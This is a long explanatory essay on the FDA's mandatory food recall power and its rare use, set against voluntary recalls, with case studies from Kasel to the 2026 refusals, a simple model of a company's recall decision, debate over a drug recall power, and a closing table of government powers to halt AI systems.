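Before 2011, the FDA could not order a company to recall food, except for infant formula. If a company refused to recall a product, the agency could warn the public or go to court. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed five pet food recalls from that period and noted that the FDA could not require a recall or penalize a company for violations during one.

The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on January 4, 2011, filled the gap by adding section 423 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 350l). The FDA has ordered one recall under section 423, in 2018, although several companies have refused its recall requests since then.

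### The steps to a recall order

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sets out five steps:

1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or lacks a required allergen label, and that it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals.
2. The FDA gives the company an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the food itself.
3. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA may order it to stop distribution immediately and tell its customers to do the same.
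4. The company can have an informal hearing within two days of that order.
5. If the FDA still considers removal necessary, it adds a recall to the order, with a timetable and regular progress reports.

In food law, "adulterated" covers both food that contains something harmful and food made in insanitary conditions, so the FDA does not always need a positive test. Congress expected some recalls without one, because it told the FDA to report each year on any case in which no test had confirmed the adulteration. Serious harm is usually harder to show than adulteration. For example, mice in a warehouse can make the food there adulterated even if it is unlikely to put anyone in hospital.

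The FDA can restrict the stop-distribution order to part of the country if that would not endanger the public. For alcoholic drinks, it must first let the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau try to get the product recalled under the Bureau's own powers. Officials below the Commissioner cannot order a recall or cancel one.

### Penalties for disobeying an order

*FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (Kaur and Ellison, 2018) explains that a company that ignores an order commits a prohibited act and may have to pay civil penalties. Before adjustment for inflation, the statutory maximum is $50,000 for an individual and $250,000 for a company, with a limit of $500,000 for a single proceeding. The FDA can also charge the company for the agency's work on the recall.

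These sums would not deter a large manufacturer, but the threat of criminal prosecution might. Prosecutors can charge some food law violations as misdemeanours without proving that the defendant knew about the problem. That threat has probably weakened. *Recall Litigation and Regulatory Trends* (Fama, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of May 2025 that discourages such prosecutions. That September, the Justice Department also abolished its Consumer Protection Branch, which had convicted executives of the Peanut Corporation of America over a deadly *Salmonella* outbreak. Many of the branch's lawyers have left.

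### Kasel's pet treats

The FDA first started the section 423 process in 2013, against Kasel Associates Industries, a Denver maker of dog treats such as pig ears and chicken jerky. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013) describes the evidence. In 2012, every finished treat that FDA inspectors tested contained *Salmonella*, as did 48 of the 87 samples they took around the factory. The inspectors found more than ten types of the bacterium, which suggested several sources of contamination, as well as pests and a building in disrepair. The FDA knew of no human illnesses, but it had received a few complaints about sick dogs.

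That autumn Kasel recalled several lots that had tested positive. It refused to extend the recall to everything it had made between April 20 and September 19, 2012, and the treats it left on sale included one product that had also tested positive.

On February 13, 2013, the FDA inspected the factory again and saw enough improvement to decide against seizing goods or seeking an injunction. But the old treats were still in shops, and most had a shelf life of two years, so the FDA sent Kasel a formal notice under section 423. The notice gave Kasel two business days to say whether it would recall the treats. Kasel announced the recall on February 19.

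An FDA spokesperson, Siobhan DeLancey, said that Kasel acted when it received a "last chance" letter, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (2013). The recall still counts as voluntary. The case supports the theory that the threat of an order is often enough, since months of ordinary persuasion had failed and the notice led to a recall in six days. But the FDA sent the notice almost five months after the September inspection, and pet owners could buy the treats throughout that time.

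### USPlabs and OxyElite Pro

In November 2013 the FDA used the process again, for OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement from the Dallas company USPlabs. US law treats dietary supplements as a kind of food. Investigators were studying an outbreak of hepatitis (liver inflammation) that had begun in Hawaii and that no virus could explain. FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) counts 97 patients, 72 of whom had reported using an OxyElite Pro product. At least 47 patients were hospitalized, at least three received liver transplants, and one died.

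The FDA sent USPlabs a warning letter on October 11. The agency said that the supplement contained a new ingredient, aegeline, and that the company had not met the legal requirement to show that aegeline was reasonably safe. The formal notice followed on November 6, and USPlabs recalled the products three days later.

The OxyElite Pro notice relied on evidence from patients, whereas the Kasel notice relied on evidence of bacteria. FDA staff reviewed the medical records of 46 people in the outbreak and found that 27 had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill. Of those 27, 17 had taken no other supplement. Such records cannot prove that the product damaged anyone's liver, but section 423 requires only a reasonable probability. Because safety evidence for aegeline was missing, the FDA could easily establish adulteration and needed the medical records mainly to show serious harm.

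### Triangle's kratom: the first order

Kratom is a plant from Southeast Asia that acts on the same brain receptors as morphine. People take it as a stimulant or as a substitute for opioids. In early 2018, a *Salmonella* outbreak linked to kratom sickened at least 87 people in 35 states, according to CIDRAP's *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*. Three companies recalled their products voluntarily, but Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas did not.

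Six samples of kratom linked to Triangle tested positive for *Salmonella*. Oregon health officials had collected two of them from a shop in Tigard, and the FDA had collected the other four. The strains did not match those in the outbreak, so the FDA had no evidence that Triangle's kratom had made any of the known patients ill. The FDA announced at the time that the company had denied investigators access to its records and that its employees had refused to discuss the test results.

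The formal steps took three days, over the Easter weekend of 2018.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, March 30 | The FDA sends Triangle formal notice of its chance to recall voluntarily |
| Saturday, March 31 | With no recall under way, the FDA orders Triangle to stop distribution and offers a hearing |
| Monday, April 2 | Triangle has not asked for a hearing, and Commissioner Scott Gottlieb orders the recall |
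| Tuesday, April 3 | The FDA announces the order and tells consumers to throw the products away |

FDA's *Amended Order* (2018) covered every food product containing powdered kratom that Triangle made, packed or held, not only the types that had tested positive. Triangle had 24 hours to stop distribution, notify its customers and issue a press release. It had to tell shops to return the kratom for destruction, and it had to extend the recall to consumers if it knew who they were. Within five days of starting the recall, it had to give the FDA a list of its customers and the quantities it had sold them. After that, it had to report weekly how much had been returned.

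On this timetable, a company with a good defence would have had to find a lawyer and request a hearing during a holiday weekend. Triangle had little reason to complain, since the FDA had already asked it repeatedly to cooperate, but the same timetable might be unfair to a company that first learned of a problem from the notice.

The order gave the FDA control over how Triangle was to carry out the recall. It is less clear whether the order brought back much kratom. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal year 2018 describes the order but does not give the amount recovered.

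### One order among thousands of recalls

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) thought the FDA's Kasel notice suggested that the agency was "ready and willing" to use its new authority. The annual reports that Congress requires show that the FDA has seldom used it.

| Fiscal years (October to September) | Formal notices | Recall orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 1 (Kasel) | 0 |
| 2014 | 1 (USPlabs) | 0 |
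| 2015–2017 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1 (Triangle) | 1 (Triangle) |
| 2019–2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |

Food Safety Tech's *No FDA Mandatory Recall Activity in 2015* quotes the FDA's report for that year, and the agency's reports for 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 are equally brief. The last line of the table comes from the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024*. The known total through September 30, 2024, excluding fiscal 2023, is therefore three notices and one order. A notice in 2023 or since 2024 could have gone unnoticed, but the press would have reported a second recall order.

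Voluntary recalls, by contrast, number in the hundreds each year. Fama and colleagues count 523 recalls of FDA-regulated food in 2025 and 431 in 2024. They report an increase of 102, but their totals differ by 92, or about 21%. Sedgwick, a company that helps businesses manage recalls, counted 517 in 2025, the most in nine years (Claims Journal, 2026). Undeclared allergens caused about a third of the 2025 recalls, and bacterial contamination was the next most common cause.

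### Suspending a food facility's registration

A recall brings back food that a company has already sold, but the factory can keep making more. The 2011 act therefore also lets the FDA suspend the registration that most facilities need to make, pack or store food for Americans (21 U.S.C. 350d(b)). The agency can do this if food from the facility has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and the facility either caused the danger or handled the food when it knew or should have known about the danger.

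A suspended facility cannot sell any food in the United States. The FDA does not have to offer a voluntary solution first, but it must offer a hearing within two business days of the order. The facility then has to submit a plan for fixing the problem before the FDA will restore its registration. As with food recalls, nobody below the Commissioner can order a suspension.

The FDA first used this power on November 26, 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico. Investigators had linked its products to a *Salmonella* outbreak that sickened 42 people in 20 states. Company records showed that Sunland had shipped some nut butter after its own tests found the bacterium. Sunland had already recalled its products voluntarily and stopped production, but it was about to reopen. The suspension kept the factory shut until December, when Sunland agreed to a court-supervised settlement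 that let it reopen once the FDA was satisfied with its safety measures.

The agency has suspended only a handful of other registrations. In March 2014 it suspended the registration of Roos Foods, a Delaware cheese maker linked to a fatal *Listeria* outbreak. Suspensions are still more common than recall orders. One likely reason is that a company can recall its old stock and still want to restart production before its factory is safe, as Sunland did.

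### Refusals without an order in 2026

At least five companies resisted FDA recall requests in 2026, and none of them is known to have received a recall order.

| Company and product | Danger | Company's response | FDA's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Dairies, milk powder | *Salmonella* | Recalled part of the powder | Warning letter |
| Raw Farm, raw-milk cheddar | *E. coli* | Refused for 21 days, then recalled it under protest | Investigation and consumer advice |
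| Imperial Nougat, cookies and candies | Undeclared milk, wheat and pistachio | Told one customer to remove them | Public warning |
| Haifa Smoked Fish, smoked sprats | Botulism | Refused | Public warning |
| Darwin's, raw cat food | *Salmonella* | Refused | Public warning, with a court case already under way |

Imperial Nougat's products seemed to be a clear case for a mandatory recall under section 423. Missing allergen labels are one of the statute's two grounds, and people with allergies can die from eating an undeclared allergen. The FDA began inspecting the California company on April 30 and recommended a recall on May 5. A week later, the company told one customer to clear its shelves, but it did not contact the others or issue a press release, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning after cookie company refuses to recall products*. The FDA then warned the public itself.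 A warning is quick, but it protects only people who see it and does not force the company to tell its other customers.

The dispute with California Dairies closely resembles the one with Kasel. In August 2025 a fire set off the sprinklers at the company's plant in Turlock. *California Dairies turns down three FDA requests for wider milk powder recall* (Pilet, 2026) reports that production resumed four days later, although staff had not cleaned some equipment that touched the powder. The company found *Salmonella* in ten lots, and the FDA found it in two further samples. Because of the conditions at the plant, the agency considered everything made there from August 7 to February 5 adulterated, whether or not a lot had tested positive.

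The FDA asked for a wider recall twice in January 2026 and again on March 13. The company offered to recall powder from two shorter periods. The FDA said on March 30 that this was not enough, but the company began a limited recall on April 20. By late July it had not recalled all the affected powder. Manufacturers had used the recalled powder in drink mixes, potato chips and cheese bread, so other companies had to recall those products.

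Kasel had also recalled some lots and refused to recall the rest, but it agreed to recall them within six days of a formal notice. Pilet's account mentions no such notice to California Dairies. The FDA may have thought serious harm would be harder to show because many customers would cook or treat the powder before selling it. But the FDA knew that some customers did not treat it. If the agency sent a notice before October 2026, its annual report for fiscal 2026 must include it.

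The FDA and Raw Farm disagreed about whether the company's cheese had made anyone ill. Seven of nine patients in an *E. coli* outbreak had consumed Raw Farm products, but the company said that nobody had found the bacterium in its products. Food Safety News (2026) noted that the suspect cheese would have left the shops before doctors confirmed the infections, so a negative test of later cheese would prove little. After the recall had begun, the FDA found *E. coli* in a sample, but it matched an outbreak from 2025 rather than the current one.

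At a hearing on April 29, members of Congress asked why the FDA had not used its mandatory recall power against Raw Farm (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). A partial answer is that the FDA had no positive test during the company's 21-day refusal. There were also only nine patients, and the FDA had far more medical evidence against OxyElite Pro. But 78% of the Raw Farm patients had used the suspect product, compared with 59% of the patients in the medical records from the OxyElite Pro case. The FDA could at least have sent Raw Farm a formal notice and seen how it replied.

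An inspection found that Haifa Smoked Fish, a New York company, had no controls to stop the botulism bacterium from growing and producing its toxin, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026). Contaminated fish can look, smell and taste normal, and untreated botulism can stop a person from breathing. Without a positive test or an illness, the FDA would have had to argue that the missing controls alone made serious harm reasonably probable. That case would have been weaker than the one against Triangle, although the potential harm was worse.

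The government took a different legal route with the pet food company Darwin's. In August 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to shut down its operations. The complaint included the case of a four-year-old boy with kidney failure, whose family had fed their pet Darwin's food. Tests of unopened packs found bacteria that matched a sample from the child. An injunction could stop future production, which a recall order could not. But Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026) reported that in October the company was still refusing to recall two contaminated lots of frozen cat food, which customers could have kept for months.

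Not all five refusals would have justified an order, but they show that companies don't always comply when the FDA asks, so universal compliance can't explain why the agency has issued only one order since 2011.

### Delays before voluntary recalls

A company that agrees to a recall may still take weeks to start it. In a December 2017 report, HHS's inspector general examined 30 of the 1,557 voluntary food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015. Companies began these 30 recalls an average of 57 days after the FDA learned of the potential hazard. One company took 165 days to recall nut butter contaminated with *Salmonella*, and another took 81 days to complete a series of recalls of cheese contaminated with *Listeria*.

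The auditors chose the 30 cases deliberately, not at random, so the average may not apply to all 1,557 recalls. A few very slow cases can also raise an average sharply. Still, the delays matter more for food than for most devices, because people may eat the whole supply before a late recall begins.

The inspector general also criticised the FDA for not always checking properly whether recalls had worked. The agency replied that it had already begun to make changes, such as setting up a group of senior officials in 2016, known as SCORE, to review difficult cases and decide how to speed them up. Long delays still happen. The California Dairies recall began at least 79 days after the FDA first asked for a wider recall.

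### ByHeart: recalled formula still on sale

In November 2025 the infant formula company ByHeart recalled all its products during an outbreak of infant botulism. Fama and colleagues report more than 51 illnesses. The company had agreed to the recall, but many shops did not carry it out.

The FDA and its state and local partners made over 4,000 checks at shops nationwide. They found recalled formula on sale at more than 175 locations in 36 states, according to a December letter from the FDA (2025) to the food industry. That is roughly 4% of the checks, but the share among all shops could be higher or lower, depending on how officials chose which ones to visit. One shop was still selling the formula more than three weeks after the recall began. Another discounted it in a promotion that started five days after the recall expanded to every ByHeart product. Several reshelved cans that customers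 had returned.

Some retailers had not heard about the recall, while others were unsure which lots it covered. The FDA sent warning letters to several of them, because selling adulterated food is illegal whether or not the manufacturer has recalled it. Companies with registered factories must generally have a written recall plan, but the FDA can only encourage shops to write one.

An order against the manufacturer would not have solved this problem. Section 423 does not cover infant formula, but it has the same limitation for other foods, because its orders go to the company responsible for a registered facility, which then has to notify the shops. In late 2023, one retailer kept selling lead-contaminated apple cinnamon purée pouches after the manufacturer had recalled them, despite repeated FDA requests to remove them from the shelves.

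## Why the FDA relies on voluntary recalls

The FDA rarely orders recalls, but companies often carry them out. In fiscal year 2024 companies carried out 1,017 recalls of medical devices, 333 of biologics and 318 of drugs, according to GAO, and food companies carried out hundreds more. Drug companies start more than one recall every working day, even though the FDA can order drug recalls only for controlled substances.

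### How a voluntary recall works

The FDA issued its rules on voluntary recalls, 21 CFR Part 7, in 1978. Under the definition repeated in FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022), even a voluntary recall involves a product that the agency considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against, for instance by having it seized. If the violation is too minor for legal action, or there is no violation, the company's action is called a "market withdrawal" instead.

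Most companies start a recall before the FDA formally asks for one. Under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company sends the FDA its recall plan and customer notice, but it can start the recall without waiting for the agency's comments. The FDA lists each recall in a weekly public report.

The FDA reserves formal recall requests for urgent situations. Under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall*, it notifies a responsible official at the company by letter or telegram, sometimes after a phone call or a visit. The notice describes the violation, the degree of danger and the recall strategy, which the FDA writes itself in these cases.

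Under Part 7, the FDA also prefers a recall to a seizure when a company has distributed many lots widely, because the government would have to find and seize the goods in one place after another, while the company already knows who bought them. If the company refuses to recall them, the next step under the regulation is seizure or other court action, according to the text on FindLaw.

### What stands behind a request

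The FDA has long acknowledged that companies comply with its recall requests partly because of the penalties behind them. *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah, 2008), a law professor's critique of the agency's methods, quotes the FDA's 1976 explanation that legal sanctions had "a vital role" in companies' willingness to recall products.

The FDA cannot go to court for these sanctions by itself, because the Justice Department decides whether and when to sue. For *Litigating Authority for the FDA*, Daval (2022) interviewed twenty former lawyers from the two agencies and found that the agencies had different enforcement priorities, sometimes overruling each other and sometimes giving way. A company that knows this may doubt that a refusal will lead to a lawsuit, especially now that the Justice Department has abolished its Consumer Protection Branch.

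A public warning is quicker because the law lets the government publicize an imminent danger to health or a gross deception of consumers without holding a hearing first. Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor whose 1973 study Noah cites, thought publicity was usually the FDA's most powerful means of persuasion. Courts refused to block FDA warnings in 1957 and 1974. The agency proposed limits on its own use of publicity in 1977 but dropped the proposal in 1991 without adopting them. Warnings can also affect investors, as they did Sarepta's shareholders during the dispute over Elevidys.

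Many companies also need the FDA's approval for their next product. Noah's clearest example of this leverage is olestra, a calorie-free fat substitute. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million and almost 25 years seeking approval, which came in 1996, days before its patents were due to expire. The FDA attached a warning that it would treat the approval as void if the company did not carry out further studies. This seemed to bypass the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing such approvals, but a company in Procter & Gamble's position was unlikely to delay its product further by contesting the warning.

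Some companies fear that the FDA will punish them for resisting. Noah cites a survey, reported in *Forbes* in 1993, in which 84% of respondents had held back potentially legitimate complaints because they feared retaliation. At a congressional hearing two years later, the Republican Joe Barton said that the FDA "never forgets who its enemies are". The Democrat John Dingell answered that a fuller look at the five cases before the committee made such claims premature. A company that expects retaliation may cooperate with a recall even if the FDA would not retaliate.

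Product liability adds to the pressure to recall, but it also gives companies reasons to refuse. A company that kept selling a product after the FDA asked for a recall would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful, and many states allow punitive damages for consciously disregarding a danger. But injured customers can learn from a recall whom to sue. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts consult, recognizes a duty to recall only when the government has ordered the recall under a statute or regulation, or when the seller has started one and carries it out carelessly. A company that refuses an FDA request may therefore escape a claim for failing to recall, but customers can still sue over the defect or the lack of a warning.

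Noah points out that companies also benefit from cooperating, because a voluntary recall gives them more control over what the public hears about the danger and how widely the news spreads.

### What an order costs the FDA

To order a recall, the FDA needs expert witnesses, evidence that will survive a hearing, and lawyers to defend the decision if the company sues. Judges have traditionally deferred to the agency, as Noah notes, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what unclear statutes mean. Losing a lawsuit could also weaken the FDA's position in later cases, because other companies would learn which arguments worked.

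Staff time is the most immediate constraint. Companies start about 70 class I device recalls a year, so the FDA would have to prepare more than one case a week to order them all. FDA officials told GAO that they might not be able to use new legal powers without more resources. In March 2025, HHS announced plans to reduce the FDA's workforce.

The FDA can avoid most of this work by sending a letter. Adrenal cortical extract, made from the glands of cattle, sheep and pigs, had been sold since the 1930s to treat Addison's disease, in which the body makes too little of certain hormones. At the doses on the label, it supplied 0.5 to 5 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day, while patients needed 15 to 30. In January 1978 the FDA wrote to 78 companies, telling them that the extract was an unapproved drug and that patients risked being undertreated. All the products left the market. GAO (1981) concluded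 that the FDA had acted lawfully and reasonably, but added that other procedures would have given people a better chance to comment. None of the companies challenged the FDA's findings, and they had little reason to, since doctors already preferred synthetic hormones.

When an industry has more to lose, formal proceedings can take decades. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw approvals for penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed and offered the manufacturers hearings, but it never held them. It cancelled the proposals in 2011, saying that the process would take too long and that the agency would encourage voluntary changes instead. Environmental groups sued to force the hearings and won in the trial court. The federal appeals court in New York reversed that ruling in *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), leaving the agency free to rely on persuasion. Although the dispute was about approvals rather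 than recalls, the FDA faced the same choice between a slow legal process and a quicker voluntary one.

### A simple model of a company's decision

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how these pressures combine. Suppose the FDA asks the maker of Ordavil, the fictional blood pressure tablet, to recall it, and suppose Congress has given the agency the power to order drug recalls. Four quantities matter to the company, with the money in millions of dollars:

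- C, the cost of the recall;
- p, the chance that the FDA will order the recall if the company refuses;
- S, the extra penalty if it does, including fines and legal fees;
- L, the liability and damage to reputation that come from refusing, with or without an order.

Complying costs C. Refusing costs L for certain, and there is also a chance p of having to pay for both the recall and the penalty. The company therefore complies when

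C < p(C + S) + L.

Let C = 10, p = 0.1 and S = 5. If L = 3, refusing costs 0.1 × 15 + 3 = 4.5 on average, less than the 10 a recall would cost, so the company refuses. If L = 12, refusing costs 13.5 on average, so the company complies. It would comply even if p were zero, because the liability and damage to its reputation alone would cost more than the recall.

To change the decision of the company with L = 3, the FDA would have to raise the chance of an order above 47% or raise the penalty from 5 to more than 60. The model therefore suggests that a believable warning of an order does more than a larger fine. Real penalties are modest. FDA's *FY 2025 Legislative Proposals* acknowledge that the agency had never collected the fees that the 2011 food law lets it charge companies for disobeying a recall order, partly because the fee scheme was complicated.

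Delay weakens the threat further. The formula uses the same recall cost before and after a refusal, but a company that keeps selling has less left to retrieve. If patients have swallowed most of the Ordavil by the time the order arrives, the recall might cost only 1. Refusing would then cost 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, so the company would still refuse even if an order were certain. This effect should be strongest for fresh food and weakest for products that last for years. However, L would probably grow as more people were hurt.

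The model also leaves out partial compliance, such as California Dairies' recall of only some of its milk powder. It assumes that companies judge the danger correctly. A company convinced that its product is safe, as Raw Farm seemed to be about its cheese, expects few injuries and so underestimates L.

### Two explanations for so few orders

One explanation is that the threat of a mandatory recall leads companies to recall products themselves, because they know they would eventually lose to the FDA. The other is that the recall power is too slow and expensive to influence companies, and that they act because of publicity, lawsuits and the need for future approvals.

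The number of orders cannot show which is right. In the table, C is still 10 and S is still 5.

| Situation | p | L | Cost of refusing | Company's decision | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat works | 0.6 | 3 | 12 | Complies | None |
| Other pressures work | 0 | 12 | 12 | Complies | None |
| Neither works | 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | Refuses | One for every ten refusals |

The FDA would issue no orders if firms recalled products because they knew it could force them to, or if they would have recalled them anyway. Abolishing the power would affect recalls only in the first case. The most worrying possibility is that the FDA rarely issues an order even when a firm refuses to recall a dangerous product, so the product usually stays on sale. If refusals were also uncommon, years could pass without an order, and the record would look much like one of perfect compliance.

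### Evidence that could tell them apart

If the threat of an order matters, a company that has refused a voluntary recall should give in once an order looks likely. The FDA is known to have sent three formal notices to food companies. Kasel and USPlabs gave in within a week, and only Triangle held out until the FDA issued an order. Three cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a specific threat with a deadline can succeed where ordinary requests fail.

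A general threat seems weaker. In November 2018, seven months after the Triangle order, the FDA published final guidance on food recall orders. According to Citeline's *Mandatory Recall Guidance Positions FDA For ‘Robust’ Use Of Authority*, Commissioner Gottlieb said the guidance prepared the agency for more "robust" use of the power. The FDA sent no formal notices in the next four fiscal years. The companies that refused recalls in 2026 therefore had reason to think an order was unlikely.

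The device record fits the second explanation better, at least for disputes over how to carry out a recall. If manufacturers know the FDA finds orders too cumbersome for such disputes, the threat of an order should not worry them much.

Another test would be whether companies act faster after Congress creates a recall power. HHS's inspector general found an average delay of 57 days in 30 food recalls, but those recalls came after the 2011 law, so researchers would need a matching figure from before it. They could measure the time from the FDA's first warning to the company's first notice to customers, which the agency's guidance defines as the start of a recall, and compare food with ordinary drugs over the same years. If food recalls sped up after 2011 and drug recalls did not, the new power would be a likely reason, though not the only possible one, because the same law changed other food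 safety rules. Congress gave the FDA power to order recalls of controlled substances in 2018 and of cosmetics in 2022, so researchers could make the same comparison for those products.

Drugs provide the best existing evidence that pressures other than a mandatory order can be enough to bring about a recall. In its proposals for fiscal 2025, the FDA wrote that the "great majority" of drug companies agree to a recall when it asks, though some delay for a long time or refuse. The agency gave no figures, but its statement that most companies comply is believable because it was asking Congress for more power and had reason to emphasize refusals.

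A recall power over food may still be useful. A drug company usually has other products to protect and future approvals to seek, whereas a kratom seller may have neither. In the model, L might be 12 for the drug company and 3 for the kratom seller. The threat of an order would then make little difference to the drug company, but it might be the only thing that could persuade the kratom seller to recall its product. This would help explain why so many of the known refusals come from small food companies, although larger companies such as California Dairies and Sarepta have also refused.

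A 1996 study by the economist Mary Olson, which Noah quotes, examined FDA enforcement from 1972 to 1992. As budgets fell and applications for new products increased, the FDA monitored companies less and switched to cheaper forms of enforcement. This also supports the view that officials avoid orders because orders are expensive. The study does not measure how companies respond to the possibility of an order, so that threat could still lead some of them to recall products voluntarily.

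### Escalating sanctions and their critics

The best-known argument for keeping strong powers in reserve comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They describe enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators begin at the broad base with persuasion, then move up to warnings and penalties if a company resists. At the narrow top, they can shut the company down or revoke its licence. They move back down when the company starts to cooperate, so willing companies avoid needless punishment.

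In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, rare use of the most severe sanctions can be a sign of success, but only if companies believe that regulators will escalate to them if necessary. They also warned against giving an agency only one drastic sanction, because the agency will seldom dare to use it and companies will know that.

The FDA's powers over food fit the enforcement pyramid well because officials can escalate in steps, from a request to a notice with a deadline, then to an order to stop distribution, a recall order, and finally prosecution. For an ordinary drug, the FDA has a large gap between sending a letter and an emergency suspension, which only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can order. The agency can go to court, but only through the Justice Department. A general power to order recalls would fill this gap.

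The 2008 article *Really Responsive Regulation*, by Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, points out that when the possible harm is catastrophic, regulators may have to start near the top of the pyramid, because people could die while regulators work their way up. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when the FDA made repeated requests to California Dairies while other companies were turning the powder into food. The pyramid also fails if regulators stop escalating, as they seem to have done in several of the 2026 disputes.

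Noah's objection concerns the lower levels, where Ayres and Braithwaite hoped most regulation would take place. Noah argues that the FDA uses threats there to win concessions it could not legally demand, and that companies give in because they cannot risk a fight. In 1991, for example, the drug company Syntex agreed to run corrective advertisements and to let the FDA approve its promotional material in advance for two years. The trade press reported that the agency had threatened to seize the company's entire stock of the painkiller Naprosyn. The law generally bars the FDA from requiring advance approval of drug advertisements.

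A company that complies also loses its chance to challenge the FDA's case in court. If it sues over a warning letter, judges usually rule that the suit is premature because the letter is not a final decision. Noah found only one exception, from 1992. At the time, the FDA told drug and device companies in warning letters that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with them, a practice it has since dropped. A federal court in Maryland let a company called Den-Mat challenge this, reasoning that the advice would in effect "seize" everything the company normally sold to federal agencies.

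The FDA has required some companies to give up procedural rights as a condition of approval. When it created accelerated approval in 1992, it made applicants waive their legal right to a full hearing if it later sought to withdraw the drug. It told objectors that they could use the ordinary approval route instead. Congress has since written a faster withdrawal procedure for these drugs into law.

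Noah accepts that many threats are just an efficient way to reach a result that Congress has authorized. That is a substantial concession about recalls, because a recall by definition involves a product that the FDA believes it could take to court, so the company's agreement resembles the settlement of a lawsuit. But in *Governance by the Backdoor*, Noah argues that even then, using a threat sacrifices the safeguards of formal procedures.

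The Elevidys pause supports this argument, because no judge or hearing officer examined the FDA's reasons before Sarepta stopped shipments. A hearing might have exposed the weakness of the request sooner, but it might also have lasted longer than the pause in shipments for patients who could walk. For most recalls, the informal route probably does more good than harm, because the dangers are real and companies seldom dispute them. The case for a hearing is much stronger when patients depend on the product and the evidence is in doubt.

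### Proposals for a power to recall any drug

Government reports recommended broader recall authority for the FDA in 1984 and 1992, but Noah writes that the agency generally resisted such proposals. In 1984, Eugene Pfeifer explained that officials feared Congress would add slow and burdensome procedures to a recall power, and that they did not want to endanger a voluntary system that worked. Congress later attached hearings and deadlines to the device recall power, which showed that their fear was reasonable.

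By the 2010s some members of Congress were trying to extend the FDA's mandatory recall power to drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs* reports that industry lobbyists blocked an attempt in 2012. On July 9, 2020, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill amendment that would have extended the power to prescription and over-the-counter drugs, but the amendment never became law.

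Under President Biden, the FDA asked for the power to order recalls of any human or animal drug, which would have extended a 2018 law on controlled substances. RAPS's *FDA seeks 10% funding boost in Biden's FY 2024 budget* reported the first request, in the agency's fiscal 2024 budget proposal, and the agency asked again for fiscal 2025. It argued that orders would remove illegal drugs from the market faster when companies stalled or refused. Healthcare Packaging's *FDA Eyes Manufacturers of Eye Drops* linked the request to the agency's difficulties with eye-drop manufacturers, many of whose products are sold without a prescription.

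The fiscal 2025 proposals also describe a problem with negotiation that can arise even when no company refuses to act. When several companies sell similar animal drugs with the same risk, they may agree to different safety measures on different timetables. A cooperative company can then lose sales to a slower rival. An order could bind all of them at once, which gives responsible companies a reason to support the power.

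The main argument against letting the FDA order drug recalls is that it would add little, since most drug companies already comply with recall requests. Drug makers could also object, as device makers have, that a hearing comes too late to save a product's reputation. Recalls can also cause shortages that harm patients who have no substitute, and the manufacturer may know more than the FDA about how quickly it can replace the stock. Congress could address much of this by requiring the FDA to consider the alternatives before it orders a recall, as the agency already does for devices.

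Drug companies' lobbying against mandatory recall power in 2012 is weak evidence that such power matters. If the companies had thought that publicity and the need for approvals already forced them to accept every recall request, they would have had little reason to oppose an order that came with a hearing. Their opposition suggests that they expected to lose something, perhaps control over the timing and wording of recalls. But industries also oppose new regulation out of habit.

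The Trump administration dropped the request. It does not appear in the FDA's *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals* or among the 27 proposals for fiscal 2027 listed in Karst's *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (2026). One of the 27 would give the FDA a much narrower power, to take a drug off the market if its maker failed to report where the active ingredients came from. Another covers mandatory recalls of food with contaminants above new legal limits, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026). In 2027, Congress is due to renew the fees that drug and device companies pay the FDA, and the law firm thinks the budget proposals could prompt wider changes to the agency's powers before that deadline.

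## Government powers to halt AI systems

The FDA can order a company to stop distributing an AI system only if the system is a medical device or part of one. For other AI systems, governments have written new laws or adapted old ones. The table shows the main powers in force in December 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Hearing | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device recall (section 518(e)) | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA | After the order to stop distribution, before any recall | AI systems that count as medical devices |
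| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A system breaks the Act's rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | National regulators | Normally before the decision | AI systems on the market in that country, then across the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Normally before the decision | General-purpose AI models |
| US export controls | National security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | None required | Access by foreign countries and foreign nationals |

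### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

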